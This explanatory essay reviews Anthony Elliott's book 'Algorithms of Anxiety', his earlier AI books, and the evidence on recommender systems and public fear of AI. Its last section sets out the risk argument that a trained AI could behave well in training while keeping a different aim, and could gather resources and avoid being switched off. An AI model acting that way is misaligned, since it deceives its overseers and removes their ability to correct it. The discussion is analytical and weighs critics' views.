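# Anthony Elliott's "Algorithms of Anxiety: Fear in the Digital Age"

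## What is the book, and how does it follow from Elliott's earlier work on AI?

*Algorithms of Anxiety: Fear in the Digital Age* (2024) is a book of social theory by the Australian sociologist Anthony Elliott. It starts from a paradox. Promoters of computer systems that learn from data have offered them as a cure for uncertainty, since people can use their forecasts to plan, yet fear about jobs, surveillance and social media's effects on teenagers has spread along with the systems. Elliott asks why people still so often assume that they need the technology. According to the publisher's summary, his answer is that people may be "as much entranced as inspired" by handing their personal decisions to machines.

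Polity Press published the 241-page book in July 2024. Its seven chapters are, in order, "Algorithmic Ascendency, Ambient Anxiety", "Automation after Amazon", "Netflix's Nihilism", "The Lethal Ecstasy of Algorithmic Violence", "The Metastasis of the Metaverse", "Machine Intelligence and Its Discontents", and "On Agency after Smart Machines".

Elliott deliberately pitched the book "somewhere between heavy-duty theory and spicy social commentary", as he put it in an interview for the American Philosophical Association blog's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* series. He described it as crossing from the philosopher Hannah Arendt to Amazon.

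Elliott came to AI fairly late in his career. According to Adelaide University's profile *Anthony Elliott*, he studied politics and sociology at Melbourne, then took a doctorate at Cambridge under Anthony Giddens, one of the best-known theorists of modern society. Several of his books, including *Social Theory and Psychoanalysis in Transition* and *Subject to Ourselves*, deal with psychoanalysis and the self. Others, including *Mobile Lives*, written with the sociologist John Urry, deal with globalisation and lives spent on the move. From 2017 to 2019 he sat on an expert group that advised the Australian government on AI. He was at the University of South Australia when *Algorithms of Anxiety* came out and now holds a chair at Adelaide University.

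### Algorithms, anxiety and the couch

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an output. In older software, a programmer writes out every step, such as moving an email to the junk folder if it contains a certain phrase. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies many emails that people have already marked as junk or not junk, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its guesses match those labels. Nobody writes the rule, and often nobody can state it. The program can then predict whether a new message is probably junk. With other data, the same approach can predict whether a viewer will probably finish a series or whether two people will probably get on. The textbook chapter *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, on artint.info, describes machine learning methods as tools "for making predictions from data". Prediction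 is the part that interests Elliott, because he thinks people turn to it to escape uncertainty.

Psychologists usually distinguish fear from anxiety by whether the feeling has a definite object. A person fears a dog on the path, and the fear fades when the dog leaves. Anxiety is apprehension with no clear object, or about something that has not happened and may never happen, so there is no present threat whose removal would end it. Freud made much the same distinction. Elliott does not separate the two words sharply. He puts "anxiety" in his title and "fear" in his subtitle, and in the interview he speaks of "taming anxiety" and of containing fears in the same sentence.

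Elliott also takes his method from Freud. In psychoanalysis, a symptom such as a phobia, a slip of the tongue or a recurring quarrel expresses a wish or dread that the patient has not admitted, and analyst and patient try to trace the symptom back to it. A social theorist who borrows the method treats a shared habit or a hit television series as the symptom and asks what widely shared wish or dread it serves. Freud did this himself in *Civilization and Its Discontents*, a title that Elliott's sixth chapter plays on. According to *The Power and Powerlessness of Component Analysis* (Smithies, 2025), a review of the new book, Elliott interprets the violence of *Squid Game*, the Netflix drama in which people in debt play children's games to the death, through Freud's Eros and Thanatos, the drives towards life and death.

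Smithies quotes Elliott's claim that today's fears are more than "cognitive distortion or derailed belief systems" and reach into people's deepest emotional commitments. If so, correcting people's mistakes about how algorithms work will not calm them much. The method is harder to check on a society than on a patient. A patient can tell the analyst that an interpretation is wrong, or can fail to get better, but a society has no obvious way of doing either, so a reader is left to judge the interpretation by how much it seems to explain.

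### Algorithmic modernity and the three earlier books

Elliott calls *The Culture of AI*, *Making Sense of AI* and *Algorithmic Intimacy* his trilogy, and the idea of algorithmic modernity connects them. Sociologists use "modernity" to mean the kind of society that grew up with industry, science and large bureaucracies, in which people measure things in order to control them. Algorithmic modernity is Elliott's name for a new phase of it, in which, as he told the Blog of the APA, "calculability, prediction, quantification and datafication are raised to the second power". Datafication means turning life into data, including people's steps, heartbeats, friendships and viewing habits. An insurer in 1900 calculated the risk of death for a whole class of customers, while a phone app now calculates what one customer will want next and puts it on the screen.

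"Raised to the second power" is a figure of speech, though, and it describes a difference of degree. The opening chapter of *The Culture of AI* comes closest to dating the point at which more calculation becomes a new phase of society. Elliott stresses the years from 1989, when Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web, to 2007, when, by his account, smartphones reached the market. But his new phase has no sharp beginning, because he also traces the underlying wiring back to telegraph experiments of the 1830s and insists that new systems depend on old ones.

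Elliott's main claim in *The Culture of AI* (2019) is that AI is already changing ordinary life through recommendations, chatbots and ride-hailing apps, and that people who picture cyborgs and super-robots are looking in the wrong direction. John Ross wrote in *Times Higher Education* that, on Elliott's account, apocalyptic fears of killer robots "are missing the point", while mass unemployment is a real prospect. The book was partly a call to other sociologists to study AI, which in Elliott's view they had left to engineers and futurists for too long. McLay (2020), reviewing *The Culture of AI*, noted that Elliott makes few claims about the nature of the changes and stresses that they are neither good nor bad in themselves, and that how people respond will determine which they become.

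Elliott calls the rise of AI "double-edged" and says there is no easy way to know in advance how it will turn out. He gives the example of drones, remarking that the people who protest against military drones may also want a drone to deliver their books. In Rwanda, drones carry blood and vaccines to clinics that are hard to reach in the rainy season, but American drones have, by some reports, killed thousands of civilians.

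Elliott's work on AI addressed fear from the start, though fear was not yet its main subject. A University College Dublin summary, *The Culture of AI* (2020), reports that he thought robots would most likely destroy jobs, and repeats his example of a robot that lays 3,000 bricks a day, compared with 500 for an average builder. He also acknowledged serious concern about what autonomous weapons might mean for humanity's future.

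*Making Sense of AI* appeared in 2021, though reviewers date it 2022. It moves from daily life to institutions. Dariusz Brzeziński's joint review, *Making Sense of AI and Algorithmic Intimacy*, quotes the book's stated aim of showing that the digital revolution also involves "advanced automation across modern institutions". Elliott describes sceptics, who deny that AI is revolutionary, and "transformationalists", who believe that a wholly new situation is emerging, and finds both views too simple. He compares national strategies in China, the United States, the European Union and elsewhere, then takes up work, inequality and surveillance. He argues that retraining is not enough, because people also need real power to decide what place work has in their lives.

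Gubenko, reviewing *Making Sense of AI*, reports that Elliott considers AI as likely to worsen problems such as climate change and inequality as to help solve them. Gubenko also complains that much of the book paraphrases other experts and that Elliott does little more than moderate their debate. That may be acceptable in an introductory book, but it leaves readers unsure what Elliott himself thinks is most at stake.

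*Algorithmic Intimacy* (2023) takes its title from Elliott's term for the reshaping of private life and close relationships by predictive algorithms. Brzeziński lists four features of it: technology engineers the closeness that once grew out of emotional involvement; users generally do not know how the algorithms work; the exchanges are based on probabilities, which makes them shallow; and one person can keep up many such intimacies at once. Elliott examines dating apps, therapy chatbots and digital companions, often through users' own accounts, such as a blogger's record of using the chatbot therapist Woebot.

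Elliott worries about what people lose when automation removes the awkward parts of intimacy. He writes, in a passage quoted in Yao's (2024) review of *Algorithmic Intimacy*, that automated intimacy is more about "the elimination of unpredictability, uncertainty and ambivalence" than about anything new between people. Brzeziński highlights his claim that people who live by predictive algorithms can shut themselves out of their own inner lives, which reflects Elliott's long interest in psychoanalysis. Trauttmansdorff, in another review of *Algorithmic Intimacy*, explains that the chapter on therapy contrasts psychoanalysis, which promised liberation through long self-reflection and engagement with the unconscious, with chatbots, which offer therapy as a manageable project with a therapist who is always available. Trauttmansdorff would have liked more on the products' failures and bugs, and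 on the different kinds of people who use them.

Even so, Elliott writes in the introduction that the threat to intimate relationships comes from the "life-strategies" people adopt around automated systems, not from the digital revolution as such. He therefore leaves room for people to live well with the technology, and he ends with three versions of algorithmic intimacy: a conventional one built on rules, a cohesive one built on solidarity, and an individualized one built on self-exploration and invention.

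### What the fourth book keeps and what it changes

Much of this carries over into *Algorithms of Anxiety*. Elliott still draws his examples from Netflix, Amazon and Uber, and he is still concerned with what happens to the self. In 2023 he suspected that people use algorithms to escape uncertainty in love and friendship, and he now extends that suspicion to the outsourcing of decisions in general. He also keeps his old motto, telling the Blog of the APA that digital technology matters mainly for what it is already doing to people's lives, and less for what it may do later.

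The new book has a different subject from Elliott's earlier work. In 2019 he treated the fear of robot armies mostly as a distraction from what was already happening. In 2024 fear is, in his words, the book's "overarching theme", and it includes fear about the future, even the fear that AI will destroy humanity. This is partly a reversal, but Elliott reconciles the two positions by writing that the fears "are transforming our lives in the here and now". People can lose sleep now over human extinction, whether or not AI ever causes it. A sociologist of everyday life can study that sleeplessness without predicting what AI will do, but can't learn from it whether the fear is justified, which is a separate question.

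Timing may have helped, since most people had not talked to a capable chatbot when *The Culture of AI* came out but had by 2024. The publisher's summary of the new book lists ChatGPT near the top of its contents, along with LaMDA, the Google language model that one of the company's engineers declared sentient in 2022.

The tone also seems to have darkened. Yao found no pessimism in *Algorithmic Intimacy* and quoted with approval Elliott's description of his approach as "full of even-handedness". Brzeziński thought the same book's picture "very far from being one-sidedly dystopian", and Trauttmansdorff also denied that it was a simple warning. Brzeziński is not wholly detached, since he later co-edited a volume of essays that includes a chapter by Elliott. Burzlaff (2026) reviewed that volume in *The algorithmic condition and its limits*. Smithies, by contrast, calls the concluding chapter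 of *Algorithms of Anxiety* "particularly grim".

The endorsements have shifted too. The geographer Nigel Thrift called *The Culture of AI* "a measured read". In his endorsement of the new book, reproduced by the bookseller Akademika, he wrote that AI can sum up people's fears and anxieties and so often makes them worse. This is weak evidence, because publishers choose endorsements to sell books, and HotTopics' review, written for business executives, calls the new book "far from a dystopian takedown". Still, the new book is probably darker, if only because a book about fear has less reason to mention benefits of AI such as blood deliveries in Rwanda.

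Elliott has since returned to one of his older subjects in Elliott and Endo (2026), *Automated Horizons*, a book with many contributors on how AI is changing travel, transport and tourism. For a writing residency at the Paris Institute for Advanced Study in September 2026, he proposed to build on both *Algorithmic Intimacy* and *Algorithms of Anxiety*. According to the project description on Paris IAS's page *Anthony Elliott*, he returns there to a middle position, arguing that outsourcing decisions to smart machines can erode people's agency but does not have to.

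## How does handing decisions to machines produce anxiety, in Elliott's account?

Elliott argues that letting a machine choose makes people calmer only briefly, and that people who keep seeking this relief gradually lose some of their capacity to choose. He calls this a cycle and describes most of its steps in his interview with the Blog of the APA.

The cycle begins when someone with too much information and too little time turns to a phone or a chatbot to ease the strain. Elliott thinks such people want to "avoid uncertainty" and to escape the emotional demands of dealing with others. An app then makes the choice, and "the demands of thinking about decisions vanish", apart from an occasional click of consent. Another decision soon comes up, and the person hands that over too. Elliott says delegation can "narrow our interests or constrain our desires", and that people's already limited capacity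 for autonomy becomes "threateningly frail". According to HotTopics' *Book Review*, Elliott calls this "outsourced autonomy", and people risk losing the active and sometimes uncomfortable work of judging for themselves.

So far this explains why people might lose autonomy, but not why they would become more anxious. Elliott comes closest to an explanation when he says that "no greater anxiety" torments people today than the need to quickly find an app that will decide for them. This can't be literally true, since most people worry more about money, illness and their children, but it suggests that looking for relief has itself become a source of worry.

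The cycle also requires a weakened capacity to choose to lead back to anxiety, but Elliott doesn't explain in the interview how this happens. The most likely explanation is that people who seldom choose for themselves lack practice and come to trust their own judgement less, so each decision feels harder than the last and they are quicker to hand it over. The cycle depends on this inference, because delegation could otherwise make people dependent without making them anxious.

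### An evening on Netflix

A hypothetical viewer, Maya, gets home on a Friday after a day of messages and meetings and wants something to watch. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, put Netflix's American catalogue at about 7,000 titles, far more than anyone could compare. When Maya opens the home page, software has already used her viewing history to estimate what she will want now. Most people who act on the recommendations pick from the first five titles in the first five rows. Maya does too, and settles on a Danish crime drama. She no longer has to work out what she is in the mood for, or ring her sister, who always has suggestions and wants to talk.

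When the series ends on Tuesday, Maya has to choose what to watch next, and she again takes what is at the top of the page. Each play adds to the viewing history the software uses for its estimates, so crime dramas fill more of her screen. A year later she watches little else and has stopped wondering what other shows there are. Then a friend asks her to choose a film for six people. Maya finds this oddly stressful and looks on her phone for an app that picks films for groups.

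Elliott does name Netflix users among the people trying to escape uncertainty, but Maya's story was invented to fit his steps and could easily go differently. She might get bored with murder stories, ring her sister anyway, or choose the film for six people without a second thought. *Netflix Recommends*, a UC Press book on how real people use the service, challenges the assumption, common among admirers and critics of recommender systems, that these systems are new, effective and widely used.

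That seems to conflict with Netflix's own figures. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) report in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on the service, which came to 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026. But they count any title on the home page as a recommendation, apart from those a viewer has already started or saved. Someone who clicks on a film there because a colleague recommended it may therefore count as following Netflix's recommendation. The 80% measures how much viewing starts from the home page, so it overstates how much viewers have given up deciding for themselves.

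### What Elliott takes from four thinkers

Elliott says that his book is, from one angle, an update of Jacques Ellul, the French philosopher and sociologist who wrote *The Technological Society*. Ellul used the word "technique" for machines and for any rationally ordered procedure that makes human action more efficient. He argued that technique "advances because it advances", meaning that people do something because they have discovered that they can. This would help explain why there is always another decision to hand over to machines. Few people felt they needed a nightly sleep score until a watch could give them one, and now some check it before deciding how tired they are.

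Ellul's idea leaves out the seller, though. According to Aridor and colleagues, Netflix tunes its recommendations to signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings because these help predict whether subscribers will stay. Keeping subscribers is an ordinary commercial goal that came before the technique.

Elliott borrows an account of "technoscience" from Cornelius Castoriadis, a philosopher and psychoanalyst, who saw it as a mixture of scientific rationality, "omnipotent thinking" and decision-making that runs by itself. Omnipotent thinking is a psychoanalytic term for the belief, normal in small children, that wishing for something makes it happen. Elliott brings Castoriadis in when he discusses automated weapons, but the idea also fits more benign products. The publisher's summary of Elliott's book describes a hope of "commanding the future, possibly even with mathematical exactitude". Nobody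 can do this, so if people want an app to end uncertainty, and not just make a decent guess about a film, every app will disappoint them. That may be why they keep trying new ones.

The cycle has a weak point, since people might be expected to notice that their interests are narrowing and do something about it. Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher of technology, helps explain why they don't. He says that digital flows move at speeds that "exceed the capacities of human perception". Maya sees a finished page but never the ranking of thousands of titles that produced it. She would soon notice a shop assistant who steered her towards crime dramas every week, but she has little chance of noticing software that does the same. Elliott compares AI to electricity, which people also use all day without seeing it.

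Elliott takes the idea of the performativity of prediction from Helga Nowotny, a pioneer of science and technology studies and a former president of the European Research Council. It is the tendency of a forecast to change behaviour in a way that helps to bring about what it forecasts. If the software predicts that Maya will watch a crime drama and puts it at the top of her page, she becomes more likely to watch it, and her watching then counts as a sign that the prediction was right. Elliott says he wants to develop and refine this idea. He also points out that neither Nowotny nor Stiegler writes directly about intimacy, where he thinks these unseen influences matter most.

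Netflix's recommendations partly make themselves true, as Nowotny describes, and partly just predict correctly what people will watch. Zielnicki and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the viewing of two million users and estimated that recommending a title to an average viewer triples the chance that they will watch it, though that chance is tiny to begin with. They also examined why viewers who got a recommendation were so much more likely to watch than average viewers who did not. They attributed 51.3% of the gap to tastes the first group already had, 6.8% to the effect a recommendation has on anyone, and 41.9% to aiming recommendations at the people most open to them.

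### Amazon, Uber and decisions that other people hand over

Amazon and Uber are also among the book's cases. HotTopics reports that Elliott examines "the predictive nudges of Amazon" and their effects on shoppers, organisations and whole industries. In the interview, he describes users of Uber, Netflix and Spotify as people who want to avoid uncertainty. The journalist Will Hutton, in a comment from *The Guardian* quoted on a bookseller's page for the book, says that machines' growing control over "how we drive, what we watch or the pace at which we work" is causing an epidemic of personal anxiety. Hutton also hosts the We Society Podcast episode *Anxiety, Artificial Intelligence and work with Anthony Elliott*, which starts with warehouses where AI helps to fulfil customers' orders.

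The cycle describes customers much better than workers. Hutton's list includes both, though their positions are very different. A passenger who lets Uber pick the driver and the price has handed over some small decisions and may be glad to forget them. When an employer lets a computer set a warehouse worker's pace, the worker has not handed over anything. The worker has good reason to be anxious, but not because of any wish to escape uncertainty, and deleting an app would not help.

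Elliott seems to be moving towards a similar distinction. For the Paris residency, he proposed to separate the effects of delegating decisions to machines on public life from those on personal life. He also planned to study how individuals experience this delegation, both those whose lives automation changes directly and those who observe the changes.

### Does delegation narrow interests or weaken skills?

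Since the book came out, other researchers have tested claims close to Elliott's, though not with him in mind. In the largest test, Aridor and colleagues analysed an experiment that covered 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommendation software as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during the experiment. If better recommendations narrow people's interests, the second group should have watched a smaller range of things than the first.

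The opposite happened, though all the changes were small. The share of plays that came from recommendations rose by 0.5%, so people relied on the software slightly more, but the number of different titles they played rose by 1.2%. Viewing also shifted from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. All the researchers worked at the time for Netflix, which has an obvious interest in such a result.

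Even taken at face value, the experiment is evidence against only a simple version of Elliott's claim. It compared good recommendations with slightly better ones rather than with none, and 60 days is a short time in which to lose an interest. Maya could also watch more titles than before, all of them crime dramas. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), an older field experiment on Spotify, fits Elliott's view better. More personalised recommendations led people to consume more, but each person's choices became less varied and differed more from other people's. Whether recommendations narrow or widen someone's interests probably depends on what the company has designed them to do.

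Evidence that help from AI can weaken people's performance on their own supports Elliott more. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers gave 85 people an AI assistant for a series of reading comprehension problems, then took it away. On the last three problems, this group solved 76% on average, against 89% in a control group of 83, and also skipped more problems. The same pattern had appeared in the paper's earlier experiments on mathematical reasoning.

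The authors conclude that AI help reduces persistence, which is close to what Elliott fears. But the participants had used the assistant only briefly, and some of them may have been annoyed to lose it. People who have just lost a calculator are also slow at long division, and most of them recover. Only a much longer study could show that people's capacities had become frail.

Neither the Netflix experiment nor the reading experiment measured anxiety, so neither tested whether handing decisions to machines produces it, the link that matters most to Elliott's title. A survey showing that heavy users of such apps are more anxious would not settle the question, because in Elliott's account anxious people turn to the apps in the first place. Researchers would have to ask some people to delegate their everyday choices for several months and others to make their own, and then see which group found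 it more stressful to choose unaided.

### When delegation does no harm

Elliott doesn't think all delegation is bad. He grants in the interview that it can bring "various functional benefits and new opportunities", and he lists spam filters and Google Maps among the AI already common in people's lives without suggesting that people give them up. His position in the Paris project, that outsourcing can erode agency but need not, is more cautious than his claim in the 2024 interview that algorithmic predictions "serve as substitutes for individual agency". It is also easier to defend, but he still needs to say which kinds of delegation erode agency.

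One test of whether handing over a decision is a serious loss is whether people could take it back. A driver who can no longer get home from work without a satnav has lost a useful ability, unlike one who follows it through a strange city. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) use "domain-specific autonomy" to mean the capacity for self-governed action within a particular area of skill or expertise. A doctor might lose some of this autonomy in reading scans but keep all of it in choosing a film. Elliott tends to write about autonomy as a single thing that grows or shrinks, which makes it harder to tell a serious loss from a trivial one.

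It also matters whether making the choice is valuable in itself. Few people find deleting spam fulfilling, but many would feel that letting software pick a birthday present missed the point. People already seem to make this distinction. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work scenarios and found that those who worried about losing personal fulfilment were less willing to automate a task. In their written answers, participants tended to want AI to do much of the work while a person kept oversight or the final say.

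The survey participants were not desperate for an app to run their lives, but their answers may not match what they do with a phone when they are tired. Participants who had already used AI for a task were also keener to automate it. Elliott's cycle would predict this, but it would also happen if people had started by handing over the tasks they never cared about.

### Emotional literacy

Elliott's remedy is "emotional literacy", by which he presumably means something like the ability to recognise what one is feeling when one turns to a machine. Maya would have it if she noticed that she opened Netflix on Friday less because she wanted a film than because she couldn't face deciding how to spend the evening. Elliott calls on governments, big technology companies, users and citizens to create this literacy together because, as he told the Blog of the APA, predictive systems have made it very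 hard for people to work out what they want from life. The remedy fits his diagnosis well, since teaching people how recommendation software works won't stop them delegating if they do it to escape a feeling.

In the interview, Elliott does not say who would teach emotional literacy, what a government should require of a company, or how anyone could tell whether it was working, and he describes his research as only "a small step forward on a gigantic path". HotTopics, which reports a similar idea from the book under the name "emotional resilience", finds it light on frameworks for action and suggests that this may be deliberate, since Elliott mainly wants readers to see the problem. His call in *Making Sense of AI* for people to have real power over their working lives was a little more definite, because in a passage that Brzeziński quotes it included "capacities and resources", and a government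 can at least provide resources.

The proposal also depends on companies that have little reason to help. Netflix wants its subscribers to keep watching, so it is unlikely to teach them to notice when they are using it only to put off a decision.

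## What does the book say about fear of AI, from job loss to human extinction?

In Elliott's cycle, an anxious person facing a choice wants an app to make it for them. *Algorithms of Anxiety* also covers more familiar fears about what AI might do to people, whether or not they use it. According to Smithies, the last chapter offers a "provisional catalogue" of these fears, and Elliott listed more than a dozen in his interview with the Blog of the APA.

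### The catalogue

Most of the fears in the interview fall into six groups. The first two are technological unemployment and the fear that AI "will make us all redundant". These may be the same fear, since "redundant" can mean laid off, but the second could also mean that there will be nothing left for anyone to do. Fears about surveillance and privacy run from CCTV cameras to "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's name for businesses that profit by recording what people do and predicting what they will do next. Fears about information include misinformation, deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of things nobody said or did) and having too much to read. Elliott also lists social media's effects on teenagers, and weapons such as autonomous drones.

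The last group of fears is about machines that surpass people. One is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, will leave human intelligence behind. Another is what Elliott calls the "mother of all AI fears", that AI will destroy humanity. Researchers call this an existential risk, a term that also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose their prospects.

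Elliott explains the nickname only by saying that people fear "an abrupt end to the world as we know it". Still, it makes sense that he ranks this fear first, because extinction would take away people's jobs, privacy and children all at once and leave nobody to recover. The fear is also unusually hard to relieve. A shopkeeper can take down a camera, but no number of safe years proves that the next one will be safe. Smithies writes that the fear of AGI overshadows all of algorithmic modernity in the book, so Elliott may also see it as the background to the smaller fears.

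### How many people are worried?

Elliott speaks of a "fearsome ubiquity of fears". Surveys suggest that worry about AI is common, at least in rich countries, but far from universal. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 for *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). It found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited. In 2021, only 37% had been more concerned than excited. In the 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

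People can say they are "concerned" about AI without being very afraid of it. People elsewhere are also more positive. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), notes high levels of worry in Western countries. But people can feel positive about AI and still expect trouble. Another 37-country survey, described in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), found widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality.

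### Why facts may not calm people

Elliott writes that digital fear is more than "cognitive distortion" (p. 158, quoted by Smithies). The term comes from cognitive therapy and means a habitual error in thinking, such as treating the worst outcome as the most likely one. A cognitive therapist might ask a patient to write down what they expect to happen and then check it against the evidence. Elliott thinks treating digital fear this way would miss much of the problem.

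Suppose an accountant reads that chatbots will replace accountants, and a colleague then shows her good evidence that their firm plans to hire more of them. Her fear should fade if it is just a mistaken belief. But if she dreads being of no use to anyone, the evidence removes only one reason for the dread, and next week she may find another in a story about robot carers. Reassuring government statistics would then do her little good. She would need someone to ask what losing the job would mean to her, which is roughly what Elliott's call for emotional literacy implies.

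The American figures suggest that beliefs matter too. Most of the rise in concern came between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys, when it jumped from 38% to 52% as ChatGPT was becoming famous. Among adults under 30, concern rose again, from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while the share who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Fear seems to follow the news and the job market. Elliott can accept this, because he says only that fear is "not just" a matter of faulty belief, and deep emotions might still determine how strongly people react to the news.

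Elliott's contrast between deep emotion and mistaken belief leaves out fears that are correct. A graduate may worry about finding a first job because they have seen how few vacancies there are. Facts won't calm that graduate either, but that is because the facts support the worry, not because of anything unconscious.

### *Squid Game* and the drive towards death

Elliott looks for these deeper emotions in *Squid Game*, the South Korean drama that Netflix released in September 2021. Its indebted players compete in deadly versions of children's games for a jackpot that goes to the last one alive. The series reached number one in ninety countries, according to Jane Elliott's *Red Light, Green Light*, a post on a King's College London blog.

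Anthony Elliott interprets fear of AI through two drives from Freud's later work. Eros leads people to protect themselves, to love, and to join together in families and larger groups. The death drive, which later analysts called Thanatos, opposes Eros and leads people towards the end of all tension and finally of life itself. When people turn it outwards, it becomes aggression. *Choose life* (Carrigan, 2022), a set of notes on the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's version of the death drive, describes it as opposed to "the impulse towards self-preservation".

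Elliott says the show captured men and women "at war with both themselves and with society", in a passage Smithies quotes from page 85. After the first game kills more than half the players, the survivors vote to go home, but most then choose to come back. They fight desperately to live in a contest they know will kill nearly all of them, and a Freudian can see both drives in that. The wish for an end to tension also resembles the relief that Elliott's phone users want when they let an app decide, though wanting that relief is very different from wanting to die.

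The players come back for the simpler reason that they owe money. PsychiatryOnline's *‘Squid Game’ Explores the Human Condition Amid Capitalist Extremes* (2024) treats the series as a critique of late capitalism and points out that the director, Hwang Dong-hyuk, began the script in 2008 while he was having money troubles. It also names *Battle Royale*, a Japanese film from 2000, as an inspiration, so audiences enjoyed death games before they had smartphones. According to The Philosophical Salon's *The Desire of Squid Game*, a North Korean propaganda site also took the series as exposing South Korea's "beastly capitalism".

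Interpreting a drama can show that an idea fits it, but Elliott would need other evidence, such as viewers' own accounts of why they watched, to show that the idea is true of society. High ratings can't supply that evidence, because people watch violent television for many reasons, including its prominent placement on Netflix. South Korea, which made *Squid Game*, is also one of the countries least worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about it, compared with about half of adults in the United States and in Elliott's own Australia. The Freudian reply that people don't report unconscious dread to pollsters doesn't support Elliott's interpretation, because it would fit any survey result equally well.

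### Killer robots, the metaverse and LaMDA

Elliott means delegation literally when he discusses war. In the interview he says states are now "outsourcing killing to smart machines", and he cites an estimate by Sir Roger Carr, whom he calls the former CEO of the arms company BAE, that about forty countries have developed killer-robot capabilities.

As BAE's chairman, Carr led the board but did not run the company day to day. BAE Systems' *Sir Roger Carr to join the Board as Chairman Designate* (2013) announced that he would become chairman in early 2014, and the company's *Annual General Meeting & Market Update* (2023) records that he stepped down in May 2023, when Charles Woodburn was chief executive.

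The estimate is weaker than Elliott makes it sound. Carr gave it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2016. The Next Web's *40 countries are working on killer robots* (2016) reported that the countries were "currently working on this tech", while TechNewsWorld's *Panel* described an industry that had "taken root" in them. Neither description means that the countries already had the weapons. At the time, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said in *Experts on killer robots at Davos* that it had listed at least six states as researching, developing or testing such weapons, and that it wanted to know Carr's criteria. The count depends heavily on how the weapons are defined. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who sat on the same panel, defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that finds or selects a target and fires without human intervention, but in a House of Lords hearing published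 by UK Parliament, a committee member said its inquiry had come across several different definitions.

A poll at the same Davos session may support Elliott's argument better than Carr's number does, since it suggests that people may be willing to delegate even their own defence. Asked who should defend them in an attack, 88% of people in the room and 55% of those who answered elsewhere preferred autonomous weapons to human "sons and daughters". The panellists thought the answer naive, but a parent who wants to keep a child out of a war is hardly trying to avoid the strain of making a decision.

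Ignorance is a poor explanation for the fear of autonomous weapons, because Carr, the chairman of an arms company, shares it. He warned that fully autonomous weapons would have "no emotion or sense of mercy", and said that removing the human was "fundamentally wrong". In 2026 Common Dreams quoted the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, demanding that international law ban machines that take lives without human control.

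The publisher's summary of Elliott's book also lists the metaverse and LaMDA. The metaverse was meant to be a network of virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets to work, shop and meet, and Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 to pursue it. Elliott names fear of the metaverse in the interview but doesn't say what people fear about it. Public excitement about the metaverse faded once chatbots arrived, so this may be one of the shorter-lived fears he lists.

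LaMDA is an odd case for a book about fear, because Blake Lemoine, the engineer at the centre of the story, was mainly afraid for the chatbot. Curtis and Savulescu, in *Is Google’s LaMDA conscious?*, say that Google put Lemoine on leave for publishing conversations in which LaMDA seemed to regard itself as a person with desires and emotions. Google strongly denied that it was sentient. According to Silk (2022), in *LaMDA, Lemoine, and the Problem with Sentience*, Lemoine had found a lawyer to act for LaMDA, and Google announced his dismissal that July. The episode fits the publisher's description of people "entranced" by machines better than any of the fears it lists.

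### Is the danger of extinction real?

Elliott mostly tries to explain the fear of human extinction, and HotTopics says that he "refuses to indulge in doomsday speculation". Even a correct explanation of the fear would not show whether the danger is real. A therapist may be able to explain exactly why a woman with health anxiety is terrified when she finds a lump, but she still needs a biopsy. The sociologist Engin Isin took a similar approach to Elliott's in an October 2026 LSE lecture, *Who's afraid of ai?*, which raised the possibility that the fear is itself the symptom.

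Some AI researchers mean the warning literally. Ball describes several of them, though he disagrees with them, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (*Prospect*, November 2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, posting that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI, called that figure "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book on the danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

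Their argument starts from the fact that developers don't write out the aims of a very powerful system, just as they don't write out the rule a junk-mail filter follows. Training rewards behaviour that looks right, so a system could behave well in training and still have learned a different aim from the one its makers intended. If the system were far more capable than people, that difference could be fatal, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. The argument depends largely on whether training produces such persistent aims and whether people would notice in time to correct them.

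Critics object to both this argument and the attention it gets. Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story on everyone else, partly by encouraging a myth of geniuses whose work outsiders can't understand. In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that predictions of doom and promises of paradise both exaggerate what the technology can do and draw attention away from surveillance, mistreated workers and unfair automated decisions. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *AI’s existential crisis*, say that when companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public should demand more from them than promises of economic growth.

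Ball gives people a good reason not to take a company's word for how powerful its product is. He is less convincing about Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, or Coxon, who gave up a job. Like Elliott, he mainly explains where the fear comes from, but an industry could spread a frightening story for its own benefit and the story could still be true. Hubinger's 10% doesn't settle the matter either, since it is a personal judgement with no past cases to check it against.

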